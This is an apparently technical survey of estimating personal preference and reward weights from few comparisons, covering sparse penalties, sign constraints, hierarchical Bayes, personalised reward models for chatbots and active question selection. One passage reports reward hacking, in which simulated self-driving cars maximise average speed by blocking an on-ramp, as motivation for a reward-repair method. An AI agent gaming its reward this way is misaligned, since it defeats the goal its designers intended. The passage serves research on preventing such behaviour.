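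Independent features satisfy the condition given enough data, but the condition is hard to verify in a small sample. Passing a simpler test would guarantee it. For three relevant features, the test requires every entry of the covariance matrix to be within about 0.01 of its ideal value. Chance correlations in 100 pairs of flats are around 0.1, so passing this test would take on the order of 100,000 pairs.

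The bounds are again useful for proportions but too loose for planning. For 100 answers, the bound for the search over all sets is about 110, even with the constants that Yao and colleagues give for an easier case than the flats, while the squared length of the true weight vector is only 1.89.

### How strong the penalty should be

To keep out irrelevant features, the L1 penalty must be larger than the slopes that chance gives the log-likelihood at zero. Averaged over $n$ comparisons, these slopes shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the penalty per comparison should shrink at the same rate. The total penalty then grows as $\sqrt n$ while the information grows as $n$, so the bias it causes disappears as answers accumulate. With a fixed penalty per comparison, the bias would remain however many answers were collected.

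Yao and colleagues searched for the best penalty in simulations with 100 features and between 10 and 100,000 comparisons, and the rule matched the results well. The theory is less helpful for choosing the constant. For the flats, the formula behind the fast rate gives a penalty of about 0.76 per comparison at a 95% guarantee, which would set every weight to zero, since even floor area has an average slope of only 0.18 at zero.

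In one of their experiments, they instead used $0.5/\sqrt n$ without tuning it. For 100 comparisons this is 0.05 per comparison, or 5 in total, the same strength as in the one-weight example. With all 20 features of the flats, about four of the 17 spurious weights would remain. Because the penalty and the chance slopes shrink at the same rate, about four would also remain after 10,000 comparisons, though they would be tiny. Removing them all reliably requires a larger constant, which also loses more signal.

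### Experiments with sparse rewards

In their synthetic experiments, Yao and colleagues used 100 features and true weight vectors of length 1 with only some entries nonzero. They drew the features of each option at random between 0 and 1, generated answers from the Bradley–Terry model and repeated each experiment 20 times. The L1 penalty reduced the error most when few weights were nonzero and when there were few comparisons. These results confirm the theory where its assumptions hold, but the experiments didn't test whether real preferences are sparse.

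For real data, they used two collections of human preferences between texts. In the first experiment, they trained whole language models to score answers, with an L1 penalty on the last layer only. On the first collection, a curve fitted to the results for many penalty strengths showed a gain in test accuracy of 0.9 percentage points for both Llama-3.2-1B and the smaller Pythia-70M. The full results on both collections show gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points, but these are for the best of 13 penalty strengths, chosen after seeing the accuracies, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

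The second experiment, which fitted only the 2,048 weights of Llama-3.2-1B's last layer, is more relevant here. The penalty raised accuracy by at least three points. On the first collection, it kept about 4.5% of the features (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. The shares were similar on the second collection.

These numbers grow with the amount of data, so they are not a good measure of how many features people care about. The penalty probably weakened as comparisons accumulated, so the model kept weaker features, some relevant and some not. The experiment also compares L1 only with no penalty, not with a well-tuned ridge penalty. Almost any sensible shrinkage might help with so few comparisons per weight, so we cannot attribute the gain to sparsity.

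### Small errors do not guarantee the right features

*Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) notes that an accurate estimate of the weights can still include the wrong features, and that selecting the right features doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. For L1 to select correctly, the features have to meet the irrepresentable condition. In its usual form, this requires that in a linear regression of each irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients sum to less than one.

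Suppose the number of windows is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with floor area and 0.6 with daylight, which are independent of each other. The coefficients sum to 1.2, so the condition fails. One unit of weight on windows can partly replace 0.6 units on floor area and 0.6 on daylight. The L1 penalty is 1 for the weight on windows and 1.2 for the weights it replaces, so using windows reduces the penalty. This remains true however many answers we collect, as long as there is any penalty.

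As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weight on windows still does too. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves the general result for linear regression, which is that L1 cannot select the correct features when the condition fails, but its weights can still converge to the true ones. Such weights are good enough for predicting choices but not for listing what a person cares about. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) warns that the condition can become restrictive as the number of relevant features grows, because there are more ways to combine them to approximate an irrelevant one.

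The correlation between rooms and floor area is 0.9. This is less than one, so it satisfies the irrepresentable condition, and L1 would select floor area in the long run. After only 100 answers, though, rooms would be the better single predictor in about one survey in five, and in those surveys it would enter the model first as we relax the penalty. If the two features were exact duplicates, every way of splitting a positive weight between them would give the same penalty, and the split would depend on the software's search procedure.

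L1 also shrinks the weights that should stay. With a penalty of 0.05 per comparison, the flats' three true weights, for floor area, rent and daylight, would typically come out at about 0.61, −0.44 and 0.19. We would need a penalty of about 0.09 to remove all 17 spurious weights in half of all surveys. Floor area and rent would then fall to about 0.38 and −0.23, and daylight would drop out half the time. A unit of rent would also appear to offset only 0.6 units of floor area instead of 0.8.

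L1 can therefore select exactly the right features only if their true weights are large enough that the penalty doesn't set them to zero. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* for a model in which every item has its own score as well as features. Under a condition like the irrepresentable one, L1 excludes all irrelevant features with high probability. It keeps all relevant ones if the smallest true weight exceeds a threshold that falls as the number of comparisons grows and rises with the number of relevant features.

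The simulations had 1,000 features, of which 30 or 50 mattered, and between about 4,900 and 60,000 comparisons. Irrelevant features were almost never selected, and the chance of selecting exactly the relevant ones rose sharply from zero to one as their true weights grew. The features were independent, which makes selection easier than when features are correlated.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the winners of Hong Kong horse races from 2,879 features. L1 picked the winner in 19.2% of test races, compared with 16.2% using all features and 16.6% using only a score for each horse. These percentages fit a test set of 229 races, which would mean 44 correct winners against 37 and 38, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results are clearer for predicting the first two horses in order, where L1 was right in 5.7% of races, compared with 0.9% using all features and 4.4% using only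 the horses' scores.

### Sparse in which features?

Whether a preference is sparse depends on how we describe the options. Suppose we recorded 20 mixtures of the flats' features, each combining a little floor area, rent, storey and so on, instead of the features themselves. The person's preference would be the same, but typically all 20 weights would be nonzero, with an average size of about 0.3. L1 would lose its advantage, whereas ridge would work as well as before if the mixtures were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

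This matters for language models because there is no reason for each number in the last layer to correspond to one thing people care about. *SparseRM* (2025) tries to find better features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then selects the features related to preference and fits a reward to them.

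Even with well-chosen features, sparsity is usually an assumption. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) assumes that users often prioritise only a few qualities of a chatbot's answers. It adds that the scores for different qualities can be highly correlated, so a few of them cover most of the variation. Such correlations are a good reason to expect accurate predictions from a few features, but they also make it hard to tell which few a person cares about.

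### Known signs

We often know the direction of a preference but not its strength. For example, hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same flat or to have less daylight. We can therefore reverse features such as rent, so that more is always better, and allow no negative weights. Unlike L1, this constraint has no penalty strength to choose.

How much a sign constraint helps depends on the correlations between features. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) shows that in linear regression with uncorrelated features, the constraint sets each irrelevant weight to zero only half the time. If we knew the possible direction of each of the flats' 20 features, about eight or nine of the 17 spurious weights would disappear. The Euclidean error would fall from 1.06 to about 0.82, but the largest spurious weight would typically fall only from 0.48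 to 0.41.

The constraint works much better when all the features are positively correlated. Without it, a spurious weight of 0.3 on one feature and −0.3 on a similar one nearly cancel, so the answers hardly count against them. Non-negative weights cannot cancel in this way. Slawski and Hein measure the effect by

$$\tau^2 = \min_{v \ge 0,\; \sum_j v_j = 1} v^\top \Sigma\, v$$

which is the smallest variance of the margin that non-negative weights with a sum of one can produce. For 20 independent features it is 0.05, and if every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.53. When it stays well above zero, any extra weight noticeably changes the margins, and the constraint acts much like an L1 penalty.

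*Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression* (2012) points out that anyone can check such a condition on their own data with a standard optimisation routine. Koike and Tanoue (2017), in *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models*, extend the theory to logistic regression, and so in principle to comparisons. Under this condition and one similar to the restricted eigenvalue condition, they find that the error shrinks at the same rate as with an L1 penalty.

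Goods with a price are an awkward case. Larger and brighter flats usually cost more, so floor area and daylight correlate negatively with cheapness, which makes $\tau^2$ smaller. Assuming the wrong sign also causes an error that more data cannot remove. If we assume that nobody dislikes living high up, someone afraid of heights will get a weight of zero on storey, however many questions they answer.

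### Repairing a hand-written reward

Sometimes we can guess the weights, and then we can shrink them towards the guess instead of towards zero by penalising only the correction. If an estate agent correctly guesses 1.0 for floor area and −0.8 for rent but forgets daylight, only one weight needs correcting instead of three, and $k\log(d/k)$ falls from 5.7 to 3.0. By the same count, a guess that is wrong on more than three features is a worse starting point than zero.

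*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies this idea to rewards for automated agents. In one task, the hand-written reward for a fleet of self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic. The cars maximise it by blocking the on-ramp so no slower vehicles can merge. The paper's method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the hand-written reward and uses comparisons to train a neural network that predicts a correction to it.

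Two penalties limit the learned correction to the hand-written reward. When the hand-written reward already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, the first penalty pushes the correction towards zero for both. When it ranks them wrongly, the second pushes the correction towards zero only for the preferred behaviour, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the reward of the rejected one. This suits hand-written rewards that are too high for some bad behaviour, as many are. The penalties weaken over time, so the comparisons can eventually outweigh the assumption that the reward errs in this way.

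In each round, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train an agent on the current reward. The comparisons are between its behaviour and that of a reference agent, which need not be good. They tested the method on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. The method matched or outperformed every other preference-learning method they tried, including learning the reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons.

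Starting from a hand-written reward was not enough by itself, since an earlier method that also learns a correction, but without the two penalties or the reference agent, did worse. Removing only the penalties made the results less stable and lowered performance in all four tasks. In the insulin task, training an agent for longer on the repaired reward eventually made its behaviour worse again. These results come from three runs per task with simulated answers drawn from the true reward, so they don't show how well the method works with real people's judgements.

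### Networks that learn to ignore noise

A neural network that computes the reward has no single weight per feature to penalise. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024) introduces R2N, a method that instead limits the connections from the inputs. R2N first removes 80% of these connections at random. Every 100 updates, it removes the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the training error would fall fastest. Over time, connections move from inputs that are only noise to useful ones.

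They tested R2N on simulated robots whose inputs they padded with random numbers. A running robot with 17 real inputs, for example, had 171 in total and learned from 1,000 comparisons. Adding R2N significantly improved three existing methods in all five tasks, and in almost half of these 15 cases it raised the final score by 50% or more. With the running robot, it helped at every number of comparisons they tried, from 100 to 10,000.

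R2N also learned faster than an L1 penalty in four of the five tasks, but Muslimani and colleagues applied L1 only to the network that predicts the reward, while R2N also limited the connections in the networks that control the robot. With the running robot, R2N did much worse when they used it for the reward alone. The results therefore do not show that R2N is better than L1 at learning a reward.

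The added inputs were also independent of everything that mattered. In a harder test, the random inputs had the same distribution as real ones, and performance fell, though R2N kept its advantage. Even then, an added input could get weight only by chance. Rooms and windows are a harder case because they carry information about the features a person cares about.

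## Can other people's answers make up for few answers from one person?

The usual L1 and ridge penalties pull every weight towards zero, even when most people care about the feature. If other people have also compared flats, we can use their answers to decide what value to pull each weight towards and how strongly. Market researchers have done this since the 1990s because they rarely get enough answers from one person. Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, note that people often tire after 15 to 20 answers in a conjoint survey.

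### Pulling a person towards the average

Hierarchical Bayes estimation uses a model with two levels. At the lower level, each person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own weights. At the upper level, those weights come from a population distribution, usually a normal one, whose mean and spread are unknown. Everyone's answers together determine this distribution, which then serves as the prior for each person. For a single weight, the result is approximately

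$$\tilde w_j = B\,\hat w_j + (1-B)\,m_j, \qquad B = \frac{\tau_j^2}{\tau_j^2 + \mathrm{se}_j^2}$$

Here $\hat w_j$ is the estimate from the person's own answers and $\mathrm{se}_j$ is its standard error. Across people, the true weights have mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. $B$ is the share of the person's own estimate that remains.

Suppose the weight on daylight has a spread of 0.5. After 100 answers, the standard error is about 0.23, and $B$ is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.053), or about 82%. After about 11 answers, the standard error is 0.7, and $B$ is 34%. If the average person had a weight of 0.2 on daylight and our person's own estimate was 0.5, the combined estimate would be 0.45 after 100 answers and 0.30 after 11.

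Averaged over the population, pooling reduces the typical error after 11 answers from 0.7 to 0.41. Ignoring the person's answers and using the population mean would give an error of 0.5. After 100 answers, pooling reduces the error only from 0.23 to 0.21.

The spread comes from the data too. If many people each gave 100 answers, their separate estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.55, or a variance of 0.30. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.05 leaves 0.25, and the square root of that is the spread, 0.5. In practice, software usually fits both levels by simulation. It repeatedly draws plausible weights for each person given the current population distribution, then a plausible population distribution given those weights.

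Pooling can also reveal which features nobody cares about. If people's weights on storey averaged zero with a spread of 0.1, 16% of each person's own estimate would remain after 100 answers, so a spurious weight of 0.48 would shrink to 0.08. If some people loved living high up and others hated it, so that the spread was 0.5, the same weight would shrink only to 0.40. Other people's answers therefore don't help much with a feature that is irrelevant to one person but important to many others.

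### Shorter questionnaires

With 20 features and 11 answers, the maximum-likelihood estimate isn't finite, so there is no $\hat w_j$ to put into the formula. Hierarchical Bayes still works because it combines the likelihood with the prior directly. Where a person's answers carry no information about their weights, the population distribution determines the estimates.

Peter Lenk and his co-authors tested this in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (1996). Business students at the University of Michigan rated how likely they were to buy each of 20 personal computers, on a scale from 0 to 10. Later papers that reuse the data describe each computer by 13 characteristics but give different numbers of students, with 180 in *Online Parameter-Free Learning of Multiple Low Variance Tasks* (2020) and 190 in *Variable Selection and Task Grouping for Multi-Task Learning* (2018). Fitting each student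 separately by least squares takes at least 14 ratings, because each student has 13 weights and a constant to estimate.

Lenk and his co-authors deleted ratings at random and fitted the model to the rest. Hierarchical Bayes could still estimate each student's weights, and how much the weights varied between students, when too few ratings remained for least squares. The weights would be less accurate with the same number of comparisons instead of ratings.

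They also worked out how to divide a limited budget between people and questions. For the flats, if $N$ people each make $n$ comparisons, the variance of the estimated population mean of a weight is about

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{5.4}{n}\right)$$

With a spread of 0.5 and 1,000 comparisons in total, the standard error of the mean is 0.17 for ten people who answer 100 questions each, and 0.09 for 100 people who answer ten each. Lenk and his co-authors similarly found that when everyone rates the same products, it is better to ask more people fewer questions each if people differ a lot compared with the noise in their answers. They assumed that long questionnaires don't make answers worse, and if that assumption is wrong, the case for short ones is stronger.

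Barreto and colleagues derive a bound with the same structure for reward models that adapt to each user. It limits the gap between the average error on the training data and the average error in the whole population. With a fixed number of people, collecting more answers from each person lowers the bound only up to a point. The bound is lowest for a given total number of answers when every answer comes from a different person. In practice, one answer each would make it very hard to tell disagreement between people from inconsistency within a person.

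Even if we knew the population distribution exactly, the typical error in one person's weight after 11 answers would still be 0.41, and only more answers from that person could reduce it.

Answers from even a few other people may help. Sawtooth Software, which makes conjoint analysis software, reanalysed a survey of 286 people about laptops and predicted four further choices by each person. Fitting each person separately predicted 52.8% of these choices correctly. Hierarchical Bayes predicted 53.5% when it pooled people in groups of nine, 55.3% in groups of 36 and 56.5% with everyone together. The gain from groups of nine is only about eight of the 1,144 choices, so it could easily be chance. The weights were also about 40% larger in groups of nine than with everyone pooled, so predictions from small groups may be overconfident.

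### A few shared rewards for many people

For language models, researchers often learn the features themselves from many people's answers. The reward of person $u$ is then a mixture of a few shared reward functions:

$$r_u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{uk}\,\phi_k(x)$$

The functions $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone, while each person has their own mixing weights $a_{uk}$. The researchers learn both from a first group of people, then freeze the functions and fit only the $K$ mixing weights for each new person.

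Suppose everyone's taste in flats were a mixture of two shared rewards. "Comfort" is floor area plus half of daylight, and "thrift" is minus rent. Our person's weights of 1.0 on floor area, −0.8 on rent and 0.5 on daylight are then 1.0 times comfort plus 0.8 times thrift. By the large-sample formula, learning these two numbers from about 14 answers would give the same Euclidean error as learning 20 separate weights from 100 answers.

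Barreto and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length, and never made mistakes. The model learned its features from other users' answers. With ten answers from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their preferences, and it adapted well with 30 answers from each. Adapting only the last layer of a model trained without distinguishing between users did no better than using one reward for everyone, probably because that model had not learned the features on which users differ.

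In *LoRe* (low-rank reward modelling), Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) combine shared reward functions using weights for each person that are non-negative and sum to one. They built the shared functions from the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each text. For simulated users with very diverse tastes, nine comparisons from each new user gave 93.3% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for one shared reward. They also reported 71% accuracy for new users in PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots by 1,500 people from 75 countries, with about four comparisons per person, compared with 61% for one shared reward.

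The 71% is not reliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the published code formatted preferred answers as plain text but rejected ones as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. When they fixed this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, and Bose and his co-authors told them that the bug had affected the published figures. The formatting was an extreme case of a spurious feature, and testing on held-out data could not reveal the problem because those data had the same formatting.

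Later tests found much smaller benefits from personal rewards. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) learn a common starting point for the mixing weights, then adjust the weights in a single small step for each new person. The starting point works much like the population mean in hierarchical Bayes. Eldagla and colleagues write each person's mixing weights as a population average plus a personal deviation, and penalize both parts. The next table gives accuracies for real people whose answers were not in the training data.

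| Test | Comparisons per new person | One reward for everyone | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | From about three conversations | 64.2% | 63.1% (LoRe), 64.9% (their method) |
| Cai and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 67.8% | 68.6% (LoRe), 69.0% (their method) |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

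Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% and 69.6% for their method, but with a newer underlying reward model than the one used for LoRe, so the table gives the fairer comparison. Eldagla and colleagues ran tests on a large survey called Community Alignment and found that the personal deviations did not help even for people with at least 250 comparisons. Most of the benefit came from learning a better average, which raised accuracy for new people from 63.8% to 66.6%.

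The shared functions also need enough data. Eight functions with 4,096 weights each have 32,768 weights in total, and Eldagla and colleagues had about 27,000 comparisons to train them on. LoRe reproduced 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicted only 61% of new ones. Their own method, which uses penalties, reproduced 72.5% of the training comparisons and predicted 67% of new ones.

To check that their method could find personal preferences, they added artificial ones to the PRISM data, with two groups wanting opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method would have detected differences this strong but might have missed weaker ones. The existing reward model may also discard the information on which people differ, as in the experiment by Barreto and colleagues. The results show that a handful of comparisons often isn't enough to improve on a good average, not that people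 want the same things from a chatbot. This agrees with the shrinkage formula, which keeps almost nothing of a person's own estimate when the spread is small compared with the standard error.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) is closer to hierarchical Bayes. It uses a new person's few answers to infer a probability distribution that represents them, then derives their mixing weights from it.

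### People unlike the majority

The more unusual a person's views are, the further shrinkage moves their learned weights from their true ones. Suppose the average weight on storey is 0.3 with a spread of 0.5, and someone afraid of heights has a true weight of −0.7. After 11 answers, their learned weight is on average 0.34 × (−0.7) + 0.66 × 0.3, or about −0.04, so they appear indifferent to storey. After 100 answers, it is about −0.5.

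After 11 answers, the typical error in this person's estimated weight is about 0.7 with or without pooling. Without pooling, the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but with pooling, most of the error comes from the estimate being pulled towards the majority. Pooling increases the error for anyone further from the average than this person.

A normal population distribution may also poorly describe groups with different tastes. Chen et al. (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that consumers' preferences often form several clusters, so a single average may describe hardly anyone. But in the simulations in *Hierarchical Bayes versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, hierarchical Bayes still performed well when the weights came from a mixture of distributions.

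If the shared rewards are frozen, they can cause errors that remain however many answers the new person gives. For example, no mixture of comfort and thrift matches the preferences of someone who wants daylight and low rent but doesn't care about floor area. The best available mixture gives them a weight of about 0.2 on floor area instead of 0, and 0.1 on daylight instead of 0.5. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a similar problem in recommender systems, where low-rank models can suppress what a small group likes. *PAFO* (2026) proposes training the reward model further on answers from minority groups, which requires knowing who belongs to them.

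It is unclear how much minorities lose in practice. In PRISM, the method by Cai and colleagues was right only 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of new users, which is worse than guessing. But each person had few test comparisons, so some would score badly by chance. With ten comparisons each, a model that was 65% accurate for everyone would still score about 37% on the tenth of people with the lowest scores. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted the people in PRISM into groups by their preferences and found an average accuracy of 65.2% when every group counted equally, almost the same as the 65.3% over all comparisons. Accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%.

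Pooling also spreads common errors to people who don't make them. Suppose the persistent spurious weight of 0.3 on photos is also the population average, with a spread of only 0.1. After 100 answers, 84% of each person's weight on photos comes from the population mean. Someone who ignores photos would therefore still get a weight of about 0.25. Adding people would make the estimate of the mean more precise, but the mean would still be 0.3.

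## Which pairs should people be asked to compare?

So far the person looking for a flat has compared random pairs, and we learned little from many of their answers. If one flat is larger, cheaper and brighter than the other, we can guess which one they will pick. If both flats are on the same floor, the answer gives no direct information about how much the floor matters to them. We can learn more from the same 100 answers by choosing the pairs carefully, without using data from other people.

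### What makes a pair informative

Each pair adds $p(1-p)\,d d^\top$ to the information matrix $\mathcal{I}$ from Firth's correction, so the best pairs have unpredictable answers and large feature differences.

These conditions often conflict for relevant features, because a large difference makes the answer easier to predict. A trade-off can satisfy both, for example when the larger flat is also more expensive. Irrelevant features don't create this conflict. If storey doesn't affect people's choices, doubling the difference in storey quadruples the information about its weight and leaves the answer as unpredictable as before.

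Choosing the pairs can also help us separate the effects of features that usually go together. When the number of rooms had a correlation of 0.9 with floor area, the standard error of the room weight after 100 answers was 0.54. If we pick pairs in which the two features vary independently, such as flats of equal size with different numbers of rooms, the standard error falls back to about 0.23. But if rooms and floor area are perfectly correlated across the available flats, no choice of pairs helps, and we would have to invent flats that break the pattern.

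Suppose we drew 10,000 random pairs of flats and asked people to compare only the 100 with the largest value of $p(1-p)\lVert d\rVert^2$. By the large-sample formula, these 100 comparisons would give about as much information about each irrelevant weight as 250 random ones. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the true weights to choose the pairs.

### Halving the set of possible weights

When a person never makes mistakes, badly distributed pairs can leave the person's weights unknown no matter how many pairs they compare. Ge and colleagues show that we can avoid this problem by choosing the pairs. They assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and that we can construct a pair with any feature difference, for instance by describing imaginary flats.

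With only two features, floor area and cheapness, the weights are $a$ and $1-a$. On this scale, the person's weights of 1.0 and 0.8 become 0.56 and 0.44. At first $a$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so we ask about a pair that would be an exact tie at 0.5:

1. One flat is one unit larger and one unit more expensive. The person picks it, so $a$ is above 0.5.
2. The next pair would be a tie at 0.75, with one flat a unit larger and three units more expensive. The person picks the other flat, so $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.75.
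3. The third pair would be a tie at 0.625, with one flat a unit larger and 1.67 units more expensive. The person again picks the other flat, so $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.625.

Each answer halves the set of weights that agree with all the answers so far, which learning theorists call the version space. With $m$ features this set has $m-1$ dimensions, because the last weight follows from the others. The algorithm takes one direction at a time and halves the width of the set until the true weights lie in a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}$. Every corner of such a cube is at a distance of $\varepsilon$ from its centre, so the centre is an accurate enough estimate. If the set starts with a width of about 1 in each direction, the number of questions is

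$$(m-1)\,\log_2\frac{\sqrt{m-1}}{2\varepsilon}$$

which is of order $m\log(\sqrt m/\varepsilon)$. For 20 features and a distance of 0.1, this is 19 × 4.45, or about 85 answers. Rounding up to five whole halvings in each direction gives 95. Halving the distance again would take only 19 more answers, whereas with random pairs and noisy answers it takes four times as many. If we can construct the pairs only approximately, each answer still removes at least two fifths of the remaining width.

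A distance of 0.1 on this scale equals 0.23 on the usual scale for the flats, where the sizes of the weights sum to 2.3. With random pairs and noisy answers, it would take roughly 2,000 comparisons to reduce the error to that level.

### What noise does to the search

Most of that advantage depends on the person always answering correctly, but bisection selects pairs that are close to a tie, which people most often get wrong. In the first question above, the margin is only 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so under the Bradley–Terry model the person gives the right answer just 55% of the time. For the second and third questions, the figures are 80% and 58%.

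Ge and colleagues therefore repeat every question $T$ times and go by the majority. If the vote is close to even, the true weights are probably near the dividing line, and the search in that direction can stop. The number of repetitions grows as

$$T \propto \frac{1}{(p_0 - \tfrac12)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of a right answer when the true weights are $\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}$ away from the dividing line. For flats that differ as much as random pairs do, $p_0$ is about 0.56. With the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, each question needs almost 9,000 repetitions, and the whole search needs about 800,000 answers.

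These constants are generous, and the algorithm repeats every question equally often, even if the first 20 answers are unanimous. A less wasteful version would still need many repetitions near ties, where $p_0$ exceeds one half by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The number of repetitions therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for random pairs. Ge and colleagues conclude that the total grows only as $1/\varepsilon$ and that their method beats the guarantee for random pairs, but this does not follow from their formula. The method does have a different advantage, because a majority vote depends much less on the exact shape of the logistic curve.

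### Two rules for choosing the next pair

Practical methods keep every answer and fit all the weights together, so they don't need to settle one question before asking the next. The first common rule, D-optimal design, chooses the pairs that maximise the determinant of the information matrix at the current estimates:

$$\max\; \det\Big(\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top\Big)$$

A larger determinant means that the plausible weights fill a smaller volume. If the answers so far have information $\mathcal I$, a new pair with difference $d$ multiplies the determinant by

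$$1 + \hat p(1-\hat p)\; d^\top \mathcal{I}^{-1} d$$

The expression $d^\top \mathcal{I}^{-1} d$ is the variance of the estimated margin. The best next pair therefore has a margin we are unsure about and an answer we cannot predict. With fewer than 20 pairs of flats, the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$ is zero, so analysts add a constant to the diagonal of $\mathcal{I}$, which amounts to assuming a normal prior.

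The second rule chooses the pair with the greatest expected information gain, in bits:

$$H(\bar p) - \operatorname*{average}_{w}\, H\big(\sigma(w^\top d)\big), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $w$ ranges over the weights that are still plausible, and $\bar p$ is the average probability they give to the first option. The first term is our uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the person's weights, because the person may be unsure. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule to help robots learn what people want, and takes the averages over a sample of plausible weights.

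Suppose we know the weights on floor area and rent, and the weight on daylight is equally likely to be 0 or 1.0. We can ask about one of two pairs:

- **Trade-off:** one flat has two more units of daylight and costs 1.25 units more. The margin is −1 if daylight doesn't matter and +1 if it does, so the person picks the brighter flat with probability 0.27 or 0.73.
- **Near-copy:** one flat has 0.1 more units of daylight and is otherwise the same. The probabilities are 0.50 and 0.52.

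Our prediction is close to 50% for both pairs, so a rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is would rank them about equally. The information gain of the trade-off is $H(0.5) - H(0.27) = 1 - 0.84 = 0.16$ bits. For the near-copy it is 0.0005 bits, over 300 times less. If the brighter flat in the first pair were cheaper instead of more expensive, the gain would be only 0.07 bits, because the person would probably choose it.

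D-optimal design ranks the two pairs the same way. The weight on daylight has a variance of 0.25, so the information about it is $1/0.25 = 4$. The trade-off adds $0.25 \times 2^2 = 1$, raising the information to 5, while the near-copy adds 0.0025. Half the base-2 logarithm of 5/4 is 0.16, the same as the trade-off's gain in bits. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) explains that the two rules are equivalent when the plausible weights follow a normal distribution.

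Volume removal, a popular older rule in robotics, selects pairs so that each answer eliminates as many plausible weights as possible. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing two identical options maximises its objective, even though the answer then gives no information about the weights. They think the rule has worked in practice because computers usually fail to find this maximum. It can still produce questions with nearly identical options, such as whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

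We can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. We set a minimum gain for each question, based for instance on how much of the person's time it takes, and stop when no remaining question is expected to reach its minimum. If the minimum for a question about flats were 0.1 bits, we would ask about the trade-off but not the near-copy.

### Wine drinkers and robot users

Market researchers developed polyhedral methods, which work much like bisection, for surveys with only a handful of questions. These methods treat the set of weights that agree with a respondent's answers as a solid with flat sides. The next question compares options that the respondent should find about equally good, chosen to cut the solid across its longest axis.

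Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, added an allowance for wrong answers. In simulations with eight questions per person and weights estimated by hierarchical Bayes, their best polyhedral questions had an error of 0.39 to 0.60, compared with 0.49 to 0.67 for random questions. The error varied with how consistent and how varied the simulated people were. They did not report how many questions this saved, but by the square-root rule, eight chosen questions would give about the same error as roughly 9 to 14 random ones. In the simulations, their method started with accurate information about the population, which a real survey would have to estimate.

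They then tested the method on 2,255 wine drinkers in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Each person answered two sets of ten questions, each set designed by a different method, and chose among four wines in each question. Later the participants ranked six cases of wine, and most participants had a chance of winning one. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

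| Respondents | Polyhedral questions | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand, no allowance for errors | 0.468 | 0.430 |
| Australia and New Zealand, with allowance for errors | 0.483 | 0.449 |
| United States, with allowance for errors | 0.300 | 0.293 |

In the first row, the fixed questions varied the features independently of each other. In the other two rows, researchers had tuned the fixed questions to the average tastes in a pretest. The gains are modest and, across all panels, just miss the usual 5% significance level. But the choice of questions could affect a business decision. Toubia and colleagues estimated from the polyhedral questions that premium wine with a screw cap and a $10 discount would capture 39.8% of the American market, compared with 44.3% from the fixed questions.

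In robotics, Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about two simulated tasks and 12 people about one task with a real robot arm. In each task, every participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. We cannot tell from this study how many fewer questions a robot would need than with random choice, because nobody answered randomly chosen questions.

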